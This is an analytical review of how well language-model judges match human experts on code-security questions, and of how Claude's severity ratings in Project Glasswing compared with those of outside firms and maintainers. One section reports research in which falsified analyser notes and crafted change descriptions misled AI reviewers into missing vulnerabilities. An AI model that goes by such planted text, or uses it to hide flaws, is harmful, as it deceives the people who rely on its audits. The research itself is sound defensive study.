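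Counting a rater's own vote in the majority can considerably raise that rater's agreement with it. If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each will match the majority of the three 75% of the time, but a fourth person tossing a coin will match it only 50% of the time. A judge's vote isn't counted in the majority either, so the fair human comparison is with an expert who was not on the panel.

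### Clear and disputed items

An overall agreement score combines items on which a judge could match everyone with items on which it could do little better than chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) separates these two kinds of items for political texts. The three researchers and 13 language models classified 100 texts from each of 14 studies, using the same written instructions. For each text, the researchers held out one human coder's label, checked whether the other two coders agreed, and measured how often the models matched the held-out label.

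In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of the clear texts but only 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the figures were about 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided people. In the first group of studies, two randomly chosen models would give different answers on about 8% of the texts on which all three coders agreed and 25% of those on which they split.

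The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts and instructions. They tested this on one study by writing clearer instructions, which raised Krippendorff's alpha between the human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models scored between 0.54 and 0.64, although two of the smaller models did worse than before.

They also argue, on weaker evidence, that these results leave little reason to prefer careful human coders for the quality of their labels. The coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team might have agreed more. People and models that find the same texts difficult can also make the same mistakes on texts that seem clear. This study could not detect such mistakes because it had no independent record of the right answers.

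Disputed items can also hide real differences between judges. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays, with reference labels set by the majority of five radiologists. They predicted from their theory that another radiologist would match the majority about as often as the five did. Three other radiologists were about 95% accurate on items where the five were nearly or completely unanimous. When the five split three to two, the three were 63% accurate, close to the predicted 60%.

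On spotting medical devices, the radiologists scored an F1 of 0.98 on the unanimous items, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 20 points behind. On the items with a three-to-two split, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the four models tested averaged about 0.76. A test made up mostly of such items would have made the models look as good as the radiologists.

For RiskyPy, the equivalent breakdown is 85% on the 33 undisputed programs and 50% on the 17 disputed ones. Any judge would score 50% on the disputed programs, so that figure doesn't help evaluate this one. Labels from a third expert would make those programs useful for evaluation, because a judge could then agree with the majority more or less often than chance.

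## How closely do current judges match experts in controlled studies?

When a judge compares a finding with a record of a known flaw, or applies a detailed rubric, it agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other. Agreement is lower when the judge decides whether code is vulnerable. One judge built for that task matched human labels on 74% to 78% of programs. Verdicts also change with the wording of the prompt and the notes that accompany the code, so an agreement figure describes a model in one set-up.

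### Matching a finding to a known flaw

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether findings matched known flaws, giving it the CVE description, commit message and patch for each flaw. The judge agreed with two security students on 48 of 50 findings, but most of those were probably easy to reject, since only about 13% of the 912 findings from the five auditing methods matched the known flaw. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches that the judge accepted. It also wrongly rejected two, so it missed roughly two of nine true matches. With so few cases, its real miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

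The judge's acceptances are much more trustworthy than its rejections. The researchers checked every match it accepted in the evaluation and found one mistake. Its wrong rejections made the auditing methods look slightly worse than they were. The researchers' own method, CREED, explained 39 of the 50 known flaws according to the judge, but two of the 11 apparent failures were the judge's errors.

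A known answer makes this task easier for both people and models. For example, one of the flaws is in the sign-in code of a program called PolarLearn. The code gives the same error message for an unknown user and a wrong password, but it hashes the password, which is slow, only if the user exists. An attacker can therefore tell from the response time who has an account. A reviewer who has read the CVE record can see that a finding about response times matches it and a finding about weak passwords does not. Without the record, a reviewer has to notice the delay and then decide whether it is serious enough to count as a vulnerability. The record removes two causes of disagreement between experts, which are differences in strictness and missing context.

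### Applying a rubric

*CheckerBench* used Claude Opus 5 to judge rules that AI agents had written for static analysers. Three annotators labelled the same items independently, without seeing the judge's answers, and their majority served as the reference label. The judge and the annotators answered three questions, with 100 items per row:

| Question | Languages | Judge matches majority | Kappa, judge and majority | Kappa among annotators |
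|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this warning a false alarm? | C and C++ | 95 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Is this warning a false alarm? | Java, Python, JavaScript, Go | 93 | 0.821 | 0.835 |
| Did the agent work well enough? | C and C++ | 92 | 0.806 | 0.852 |
| Did the agent work well enough? | Java, Python, JavaScript, Go | 95 | 0.852 | 0.883 |
| Does the rule capture the flaw? | C and C++ | 89 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
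| Does the rule capture the flaw? | Java, Python, JavaScript, Go | 92 | 0.813 | 0.832 |

Annotators agreed least on the last question, even though it was the only one for which they saw the patch for the known flaw. This is probably because they had to score a rule out of 10 and compare the score with a pass mark of 7 for C and C++ and 8 for the other languages. Two people can understand a flaw equally well and still disagree on whether a rule deserves a 6 or a 7. A known answer helps most when annotators only have to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same thing.

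The judge's kappa is slightly below the annotators' in every row, and even this comparison favors the judge, because only the judge was compared with a majority. The published counts allow a fairer comparison. All three annotators agreed on 543 of the 600 items and split two to one on the other 57, so two annotators agreed on 93.7% of items on average. A judge that always sided with the majority would match an individual annotator 96.8% of the time, which is the agreement ceiling. Claude Opus 5 contradicted the majority on 44 items. Its average agreement with an individual annotator is 89.5% if the annotators were unanimous on all 44, and 94.4% if they were split on all 44. It was therefore at worst slightly worse than a typical annotator and at best about as good.

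Of these items, the 200 warnings are the closest to a security verdict. The judge dismissed five of the 149 warnings that the majority considered real (3%) and accepted seven of the 51 that the majority considered false alarms (14%). On this evidence, it is a fairly safe filter because it rarely dismisses a real warning. But the annotators had backgrounds in computer science and software development, and security specialists might have classified some warnings differently.

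### Deciding whether code is vulnerable

In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on labelled programs to serve as a judge called VC-Judge. It checks code that other models write or repair for the paper's secure coding benchmark, CoV-Eval. Each task targets one type of weakness and the prompt names it, so VC-Judge only has to decide whether that weakness is present. The two raters in the Copilot study agreed almost perfectly on this kind of question.

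The table gives each model's agreement with human experts. The percentages imply that the three sets contained 216, 240 and 240 programs.

| Judge | Original tasks | Harder tasks | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.8% | 70.4% |

Mou and colleagues do not report kappa, but it can be estimated from their results. They also report how far each judge's share of "secure" verdicts differed from the experts'. Together with the agreement rates, these differences give the number of flaws each judge missed and the number of false alarms it raised. On the original tasks, for instance, VC-Judge missed 25 flaws and raised 22 false alarms. Other tools and models made enough errors of each kind to show that at least 88 of these 216 programs were vulnerable and at least 92 were secure. Any split within those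 limits gives VC-Judge a kappa of about 0.55.

The same method gives VC-Judge a kappa between 0.28 and 0.49 on the harder tasks. Kappa is 0.28 if only 63 of the 240 programs were vulnerable. In that case, a judge that called every program secure would have matched 177 labels, compared with 178 for VC-Judge.

The result on the original tasks may also be too favourable. VC-Judge's training data include 216 model-written programs labelled by three master's students, and the validation set for these tasks is the same size. If the programs are the same, the 78.2% partly reflects recall of labels seen in training. The results do not include a figure for agreement between the experts, so it is unclear how many mismatches are mistakes by the judge and how many occur on programs where experts would disagree.

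Mou and colleagues also tested VC-Judge on a second benchmark, where it detected between 89% and 100% of flaws in five programming languages. These rates appear to cover only vulnerable programs, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Two other judges that give open verdicts scored very differently. The RiskyPy judge averaged a kappa of 0.465, while *CIPHER*'s judge of cryptographic code reached 0.772. The programs, definitions and raters all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the models.

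In another design, experts grade the judge's work. *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis* used judges to compare a model's summaries of what scripts do with summaries that experts had written for more than 1,000 clean and malicious scripts. The researchers then assessed the judges' evaluations by hand. Such a review can reveal poor reasoning that a verdict alone would hide. However, a reader who sees a judge's explanation before forming an opinion may be persuaded by it, so expert approval of a judge's evaluation is weaker evidence than agreement between independent labels.

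A model's leniency in judging one property of code, such as correctness, is evidently a poor guide to its leniency in judging another, such as security. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether Java and Python functions did what their descriptions required, and checked the answers against tests. GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight, but it accepted half of the wrong functions. On the original CoV-Eval tasks, the same model was too strict about security and called 13 percentage points fewer programs secure than the experts did.

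### Tracing a flaw to its origin

*VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked a person and an agent to name the commit (the recorded change to a project's code) that first introduced a vulnerability, which determines which versions of the software are affected. Each question had thousands of possible answers. The person, one of the paper's authors, had nine years of programming experience. The person and the agent named exactly the same commit for 71 of 100 CVEs.

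Kappa for this result is 0.707, almost the same as the raw agreement, because two random picks would rarely match. The median vulnerability had 1,690 candidate commits, and the agreement expected by chance was about 1%. On a balanced yes-or-no question, two raters would need to agree on 85% of items to reach the same kappa. Ranking this agent against judges that give yes-or-no verdicts is therefore misleading.

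Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as introducing a flaw. The Java library pac4j began accepting unsigned identity tokens in 2016. In 2018 its developers moved the faulty code to a new file, and two existing tools that trace the history of individual lines identified the move as the source of the flaw. The agent searched the whole history for the faulty pattern and found the 2016 commit. Using the later date would wrongly mark two years of vulnerable versions as safe.

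A second person settled the 29 disagreements after seeing the first person's notes and the agent's reasoning. The agent's recall against the finished benchmark is 84.4%, up from an initial 71%, so the second person must have sided with the agent in many of the disputes, probably at least 13. The agent may have been right more often than the first annotator, or its explanations may have been persuasive. Lu and colleagues say the agent's overall score of 89.3% is not an independent evaluation, because the agent helped create the reference labels. A security engineer with 16 years of experience later confirmed a random sample of 11 answers.

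### Notes that change a verdict

Judges often receive more than code. Their input may include the output of a static analyser, which can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured the effect of such errors using vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, each paired with its patched version. Their analyser wrote notes about risky operations in each function and the checks that protected them. The researchers then falsified some notes. False assurances described a missing check as present, and false alarms described an existing check as missing. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code contained only a return statement.

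False assurances did more damage. The DeepSeek model `deepseek-chat` recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms were intended to mislead the model, but they raised the share of patched functions it correctly called safe from 67% to 79%. An alarm seems to make the model look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds.

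Accuracy alone can hide such effects, because a model that already flags nearly everything has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note pulled verdicts towards its own claim:

```
assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)
alarm shift     = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)
asymmetry       = assurance shift − alarm shift
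```

The assurance shift is measured on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on patched ones. If a note only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero. After seeing results from four model configurations, the researchers committed to their prediction before testing it on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 across the new models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of them. Four of the new models detected significantly fewer vulnerable functions when given false assurances, with detection rates falling by 13 to 19 percentage points.

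The models could often have caught the false notes. In its ordinary audits, `deepseek-chat` disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It had missed false assurances mainly because it did not check reassuring notes unless told to.

These experiments used dataset labels as the reference, and each model saw one function at a time. Without notes, `deepseek-chat` was right on about 59% of functions, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this low accuracy may be due to the test set, since most functions of this kind cannot be judged in isolation. The comparison between true and false notes is more reliable than the accuracy figures because the code is the same in both conditions.

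Other text around the code can also affect judgments. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which crafted descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. They also cite Thornton's 100-sample benchmark, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. A validation study that gives the judge clean code would not reveal either kind of weakness.

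### Prompts, repeated runs and a judge's own code

The wording of a prompt can change how strict a judge is without changing its agreement with experts much. Mou and colleagues tested three prompts on each of their judges. In these results for GPT-4-turbo, each cell gives its agreement with experts, followed by the number of percentage points by which its share of "secure" verdicts exceeded or fell short of theirs:

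| Prompt | Original tasks | Harder tasks | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes worked examples | 76.9%, +1.9 | 70.8%, −2.5 | 68.3%, +13.3 |
| asks for an analysis | 73.6%, −17.1 | 63.8%, −17.9 | 69.2%, −13.3 |
| asks only for a verdict | 76.4%, −13.4 | 72.5%, 0.0 | 71.7%, −8.3 |

On repaired code, the first two prompts gave almost the same agreement, but the model overstated the share of secure programs by 13 points with one prompt and understated it by 13 points with the other. A researcher who compared two coding models using a different judge prompt for each could mistake the effect of the prompts for a large difference in security.

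A judge can also get the total right while getting many individual verdicts wrong. On the harder tasks, GPT-4-turbo with the verdict-only prompt rated exactly the same share of programs secure as the experts did, but it disagreed with them on 66 of the 240 programs. It missed 33 flaws and raised 33 false alarms, which cancelled out.

VC-Judge's advantage over general models also depends partly on the prompt. On the original tasks, GPT-4o with worked examples matched 168 labels and VC-Judge matched 169. VC-Judge's agreement on repaired code fell from 77.9% to 60.0% when its prompt included examples.

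There is less evidence on whether a judge repeats its own verdicts. Liu and Gao cite earlier findings that models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. When they tested another explanation for their own results, they found that prompt changes unrelated to the code flipped verdicts about as often as in those results. The agreement figures in this section appear to rest on one verdict per item. *CheckerBench*, for instance, keeps the judge's first valid answer and forbids asking again because of a low score. This prevents researchers from picking the answer they prefer, but it doesn't measure stability. Human raters are also inconsistent, as shown by the CVSS users who changed their severity band on 43% of repeated ratings, so a judge's inconsistency should be compared with theirs.

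Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model or family. *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis* lists it as a factor in judge quality, but its summary gives no measurement. The developer-assumptions study avoided the problem by using an OpenAI judge for methods built on an Anthropic model. In *CheckerBench*, Claude Opus 5 judged rules written by several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which came first with two of the three agent frameworks. The rules also had to pass executable checks, so that ranking is not evidence of bias. However, the validation reports agreement by question and analyser, not by the model that wrote the rule, so it cannot rule bias out. The size of the effect on security verdicts remains unclear.

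### Which results carry over?

The studies use different measures, and only some allow a comparison with human agreement. A dash means there is no figure for human–human agreement.

| Source | Judge | Question | Items and human raters | Human–human | Judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* | GPT-5.4 | does the finding match the known flaw? | 50 findings, two security students | 100% | 96% |
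| *CheckerBench* | Claude Opus 5 | three rubric questions | 600 judgments, three annotators | kappa 0.872 | kappa 0.852 |
| Mou and colleagues | VC-Judge | is the named weakness present? | about 696 programs, human experts | – | 74% to 78% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | is the program secure? | 50 programs, two software engineers | kappa 0.361 | kappa 0.465 on average |
| Lu and colleagues | VIC-Agent | which commit introduced the flaw? | 100 CVEs, one annotator | – | kappa 0.707 |

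Newer models will probably also be reliable as matching judges, because matching mostly requires careful reading, which models already do well. That reliability is less likely to extend to vague CVE records, which leave more room for interpretation. The absolute figures for VC-Judge, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo do little to predict how a current model would perform, because models have since improved a great deal and the tasks all derive from 54 short coding scenarios.

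The finding that models rely too heavily on reassuring notes has better support, since it appeared across models from four vendors. The size of the effect is much less predictable. False assurances lowered `qwen-plus`'s detection rate by one point on the first set of functions and by 11 on another.

Remedies can also fail on new code. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised `deepseek-chat`'s detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that remedy. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Another remedy added a separate step that checked each note and showed the model which ones the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised detection from 54% to 66%. For `qwen-plus`, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

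Several of the human checks are too small to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one. A judge whose true agreement with experts was 88% would still match at least 48 of 50 labels about one time in 20. Liu and Gao used two models to label how auditors had responded to the notes, and their first author agreed with both models on all 20 answers checked. A labeller with a true agreement of 86% would also match all 20 labels about one time in 20.

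Even the 600 comparisons in *CheckerBench* are not enough to rank agents with similar scores. Its judge normally examines at most ten warnings per rule. When it examined every recorded warning in one round of results, 81 of the 1,940 rules that had passed now failed, and a different agent ranked first. The original leader had passed 122 of 300 tasks, while the new one passed 119 under the stricter check. The judge contradicts the human majority on 7% of items, which makes it accurate enough to show that agents fail most of these tasks, but differences of a few tasks between the best agents are well within its margin of error.

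## What happened when Claude's severity ratings met outside reviewers?

Security firms working for Anthropic put flaws in the same severity band as Claude, Anthropic's language model, 88% of the time. The maintainers of the affected software agreed with Claude much less often and usually rated flaws lower. The 88% figure probably overstates how well Claude rates severity, because it leaves out about two thirds of the flaws that the firms confirmed and because the firms could probably see Claude's rating before they gave their own.

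These figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers do. Partner companies use Claude Mythos Preview on their own products, while Anthropic uses it and other Claude models on open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their products do not appear in the public record.

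### Three ratings for one flaw

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a search in which an agent reads a project's code, runs the program to test for suspected flaws, and writes a report on any it finds. Another agent then checks whether each flaw is "real and interesting", which filters out minor problems. The team sent the most severe of the remaining flaws to human reviewers.

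One of six security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If it is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainers, who may publish their own rating. A flaw can therefore have separate ratings from Claude, the firm and the maintainers.

### From 198 reports to 1,752

At the launch, Carlini and colleagues said that expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports. The contractors chose the same severity as Claude for 89% of them and were within one severity level for 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that these figures did not show how often Mythos had mistakenly flagged safe code.

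By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them severe, meaning high or critical. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as severe (62.4%).

That leaves 493 flaws that were real but not confirmed as severe, so exact agreement on the real flaws was at most 1,094 out of 1,587, or 69%. This is well below the 89% from April. The first 198 reports may have been unusually clear cases.

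It is tempting to conclude from the May figures that Claude exaggerates. But a judge that was equally accurate on severe and less severe flaws could produce the same result if reviewers checked only its severe ratings. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 real flaws are severe, and that the judge puts 90% of each group on the right side of the line:

| | Judge: severe | Judge: less severe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 180 | 20 |
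| Truly less severe | 80 | 720 |

Reviewers who see only the 260 flaws in the first column would confirm 69% of them as severe and would not see the 20 that the judge underrated. This invented judge fits the published figures well, since Claude rated 27% of its findings severe and reviewers confirmed 69% of the real ones they checked. Other combinations would also fit, including some in which Claude does exaggerate.

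Anthropic used the May rates to project that the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 confirmed severe vulnerabilities. That assumes the unreviewed findings are like the reviewed ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, considers this unlikely because the firms probably did not receive a random sample.

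### The comparison in November

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings as of 2 November. The dashboard pools findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
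| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

The firms chose the same band as Claude for 1,643 findings (88.0%) and were within one band for 97.9%. Chance agreement is 46%, so kappa is 0.78. Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements, including 110 in which the firm lowered a critical rating to high. The firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's critical ratings. These ratings were good evidence that a flaw was severe but did not reliably separate critical flaws from high ones.

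The firms in this table confirmed 96% of Claude's severe ratings (1,373 of 1,430), compared with 69% of the real flaws in May. Claude may have improved, but the table also omits many disagreements. It covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of flaws the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports severe flaws first. If a firm lowers a flaw from high to medium, that flaw is less likely to reach the ledger and appear in the table.

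The effect seems to be large. By May, reviewers had declined to confirm Claude's severe rating for 493 real flaws, but the November table has only 57 findings that Claude rated severe and a firm rated medium or low. At least 436 such findings are missing from the table, unless the firms later revised their ratings or some of the findings were duplicates that never got a rating. Adding 436 disagreements would lower exact agreement from 88% to 71%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the table leaves out about 4,100 of the 6,009 findings the firms had confirmed by November.

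The dashboard also reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings the firms reviewed were real. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions this rate because the ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. It treats the duplicates as flaws that someone else found first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own.

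Anthropic counts duplicates as real, so the rate can be high even when there are many of them. It also counts flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model. The 94.2% is therefore closer to the share of findings that describe a real defect than to the share that maintainers would call vulnerabilities.

### Ratings from maintainers

Anthropic's table compares Claude's ratings only with the firms'. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, covers the ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. As of September, Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The percentages imply at least 117 findings. For at least 40% of the findings, Claude's rating must have been high or critical and the maintainer's lower,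 so their ratings matched on at most 60%.

Echo's count, which Help Net Security reports, is smaller but more detailed. Of the 88 security advisories published by late May, 27 had CVE identifiers. Echo compared Claude's ratings of these with ratings from maintainers and independent CVSS scoring:

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Maintainers and CVSS scoring | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

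Claude's severity ratings matched the reviewers' for 13 of the 27 flaws (48%). Claude rated 13 of the others higher than the reviewers did and one lower, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. The reviewers agreed with only one of Claude's eight critical ratings. Kappa, calculated from the counts, is 0.16.

Agreement of 48% would be unremarkable between people, since only 55% of the ratings in the CVSS survey matched the published band. The direction of the errors is more informative, although some imbalance is expected because reviewers cannot raise a critical rating and Claude had rated 23 of the 27 flaws high or critical. VulnCheck and Echo both sell security products, and neither count has a sample as large as the firms'.

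### Two flaws that Claude rated critical

Temporal Server keeps track of long-running jobs, called workflows, and separates its users into areas called namespaces. Claude reported that someone in one namespace could manipulate or delete workflows in another, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers gave it a CVSS score of 2.3, which is low. According to Help Net Security, the attacker must control a namespace that already holds a privileged internal credential, and can affect only workflows they know about.

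The other flaw is in MinIO, a storage system that can spread files over several servers. It lets an attacker read files outside the storage folders. Claude rated it critical, a security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. The attacker cannot change files and needs a token signed with the cluster's main password. Installations on a single server are not affected, according to PT Security's *Claude*, a list of flaws credited to the model.

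Help Net Security's explanation is that source code rarely reveals such conditions. This is only partly convincing for MinIO, because the server has to check the token, so the requirement must be in the code. But the code cannot show who holds the token in practice. In most installations, it is presumably only people who already control the cluster, and the flaw gives them little new power. Claude may have overlooked the token requirement or given it too little weight.

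The raters may also have measured different things. Anthropic's glossary defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, while CVSS scores also depend on how hard the attack is to carry out. Someone who rated impact alone could reasonably call the deletion of other users' workflows critical. In an earlier analysis, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) noted that the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each rating, so the three groups might not have used the same method.

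### Five claimed vulnerabilities in curl

The dispute over curl was about whether the reported flaws were vulnerabilities at all. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report that someone with access to Mythos produced for the project in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Three were false positives that described limitations curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan covered curl's source code directories, so the model may not have taken the documentation into account.

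The rate of one success in five comes from a very small sample, and curl is an unusually hard target. Its developers had already scanned it with several other AI tools, which led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. The Mythos report also described bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities. It covered about 20 bugs in all, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model seems to have been good at finding defects in curl and worse at deciding which of them were vulnerabilities.

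In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends Claude's reports to maintainers who want them without waiting for human review. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, curl had received a larger batch of 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 for which VulnCheck gives results, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six, all of low severity, and not yet decided on nine. The final share of real vulnerabilities among the 34 will therefore be between 18% and 44%. This is lower than the firms' 94.2% partly because curl counted only vulnerabilities, but curl is also just one heavily tested project.

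No other AI developer appears to have published a comparison of its model's severity ratings with those of outside reviewers. Stenberg says AI tools from other companies, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, probably led to a dozen or more of curl's CVEs, but that count covers only successes and includes no severity ratings to compare. The internet company Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos and rated 400 of them severe. Its team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account does not include the rate.

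### Why the firms agreed more than the maintainers did

Checking mainly the findings that Claude rated severe affects both groups, so it is unlikely to be the main reason. Claude had rated 77% of the findings in the firms' table high or critical, and 91.5% of those in VulnCheck's count. But the ledger is more likely to include flaws that the *firms* rated severe, and this does affect the comparison. It removes cases where a firm lowered Claude's rating but keeps those where only the maintainer lowered it.

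The firms could probably also see Claude's rating, which could have biased their own ratings towards it. Anthropic records Claude's rating on the report before any outside review and describes the firms as re-assessing the severity. Its descriptions of the process don't mention hiding the rating.

Agreement of 88% is high for independent severity ratings, since two CVSS users picked the same band only 41% of the time. But those users had only short descriptions of hard cases, whereas the firms had full reports and had reproduced the flaws. It is therefore unknown how much of the 88% agreement came from the firms seeing Claude's rating.

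The two groups also have different interests. The firms work for Anthropic, while maintainers have to fix the flaw and answer to their users, so a lower rating can take some pressure off them. This incentive will probably grow in 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will then aim to publish severe flaws after 30 days and others after 45, and will generally accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree. The accepted rating determines the deadline, so its acceptance isn't evidence that the maintainer is right.

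Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because Claude lacks context. Maintainers often have project-specific rules for severity, which the firms take into account but Claude cannot see. This explanation fits the Temporal case well and the curl case even better. But if the firms had all the relevant context, their ratings should be close to the maintainers', and for MinIO the firm's rating was still one band higher than the maintainers'. Missing context also does not readily explain the 56 findings that the firms rated higher than Claude did.

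These explanations are compatible, and the published totals cannot distinguish between them. Comparing all three ratings on the same findings would remove differences in the mix of flaws, but it would not show whether Claude's rating had influenced a firm.

### Severe flaws that Claude rated low

If Claude rates a flaw too high, reviewers lose some time, but if it rates a severe flaw low, they may not check it for months, or at all. The Glasswing figures contain little evidence on how often Claude underrates severe flaws, because its ratings largely determined what people checked.

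By May, reviewers had checked 28% of the findings that Claude rated severe. Help Net Security puts the total number of reviewed findings at 1,900, which means reviewers had checked only about 150 of the 16,817 lower-rated findings, or roughly 1%. The agent that discards uninteresting reports also prevents people from seeing any severe flaw it wrongly classifies as minor.

The November table includes 438 findings that Claude rated medium or low. The firms rated 38 of them (8.7%) high or critical. Claude rated 34 of the 438 low, and the firms rated three of those critical. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%.

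The share of severe flaws that Claude recognises as severe depends heavily on this rate. Take Anthropic's projection of about 3,900 confirmed severe flaws among the findings that Claude rated severe in May, and suppose that some share of the 16,817 lower-rated findings were severe too:

| Share of lower-rated findings that are severe | Severe flaws underrated | Severe flaws that Claude rated severe |
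|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 170 | 96% |
| 8.7% | about 1,460 | 73% |

The second row is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic reports severe flaws first, so a medium finding that a firm raised to high is more likely to be on the ledger than one that stayed medium. Many of the unreviewed findings may also be duplicates or not real. But the first row is only an assumption, and the published figures don't rule out a rate between the two. Neither row counts severe flaws that Claude failed to find.

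The reports that Anthropic sends straight to maintainers could provide better evidence. By May it had sent 1,129 findings without prior review, at the maintainers' request, and Claude had rated 175 of them severe. The maintainers therefore received 954 findings with lower ratings, several times as many as the firms had reviewed. If they publish their own ratings for most of these, researchers will be able to estimate how often Claude underrates a severe flaw, at least in projects that ask to see everything.

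## Can tests and exploits replace expert opinion as the reference?

Tests and exploits can replace expert opinion on whether a particular flaw exists. An input that makes a program break a security property proves the flaw, whatever reviewers think of the code. But if a search finds no such input, the code may still be vulnerable. If researchers label that code "safe", the label may be wrong, and a judge that correctly reports the flaw will be marked wrong.

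### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that a share π of the functions in a sample are vulnerable, and that a search finds a trigger for a share s of the real flaws and never raises a false alarm. The functions without a trigger get the label "safe", and some of these labels are wrong:

```
share of "safe" labels that are wrong = π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)
```

If 50 of 100 functions are vulnerable and an exploit search triggers the flaws in 60% of those, it labels 30 functions "vulnerable" and the other 70 "safe". Twenty of those 70 (29%) are vulnerable. A perfect judge would match only 80 of the 100 labels, while a judge that recognised only the flaws the search could trigger would match all 100.

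### How VulValidate checks a label

Zhang and Chen designed VulValidate to avoid this mistake. They used it to audit all 35,849 functions labelled "vulnerable" in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. An agent running Claude Opus 5.0 did the audit for about $60,000, or less than $2 per label. The old labels needed checking, since about a tenth of the distinct functions labelled "vulnerable" are also labelled "non-vulnerable" elsewhere in these datasets.

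The agent first rebuilds the program as it was just before the fix and compares the dataset's copy of the function with the original, because some copies are incomplete. One BigVul entry has only 23 lines of a 129-line function and lacks the part with the flaw, so it runs without an error.

The agent then reads the patch and plans an attack. The patch for zstd, a compression library, changed four functions, and the agent suspected that one of them wrote the first byte of a table without checking that the output buffer had room. It chose AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program and reports any access outside the permitted memory. Without these checks, the program would write the byte to neighbouring memory without crashing.

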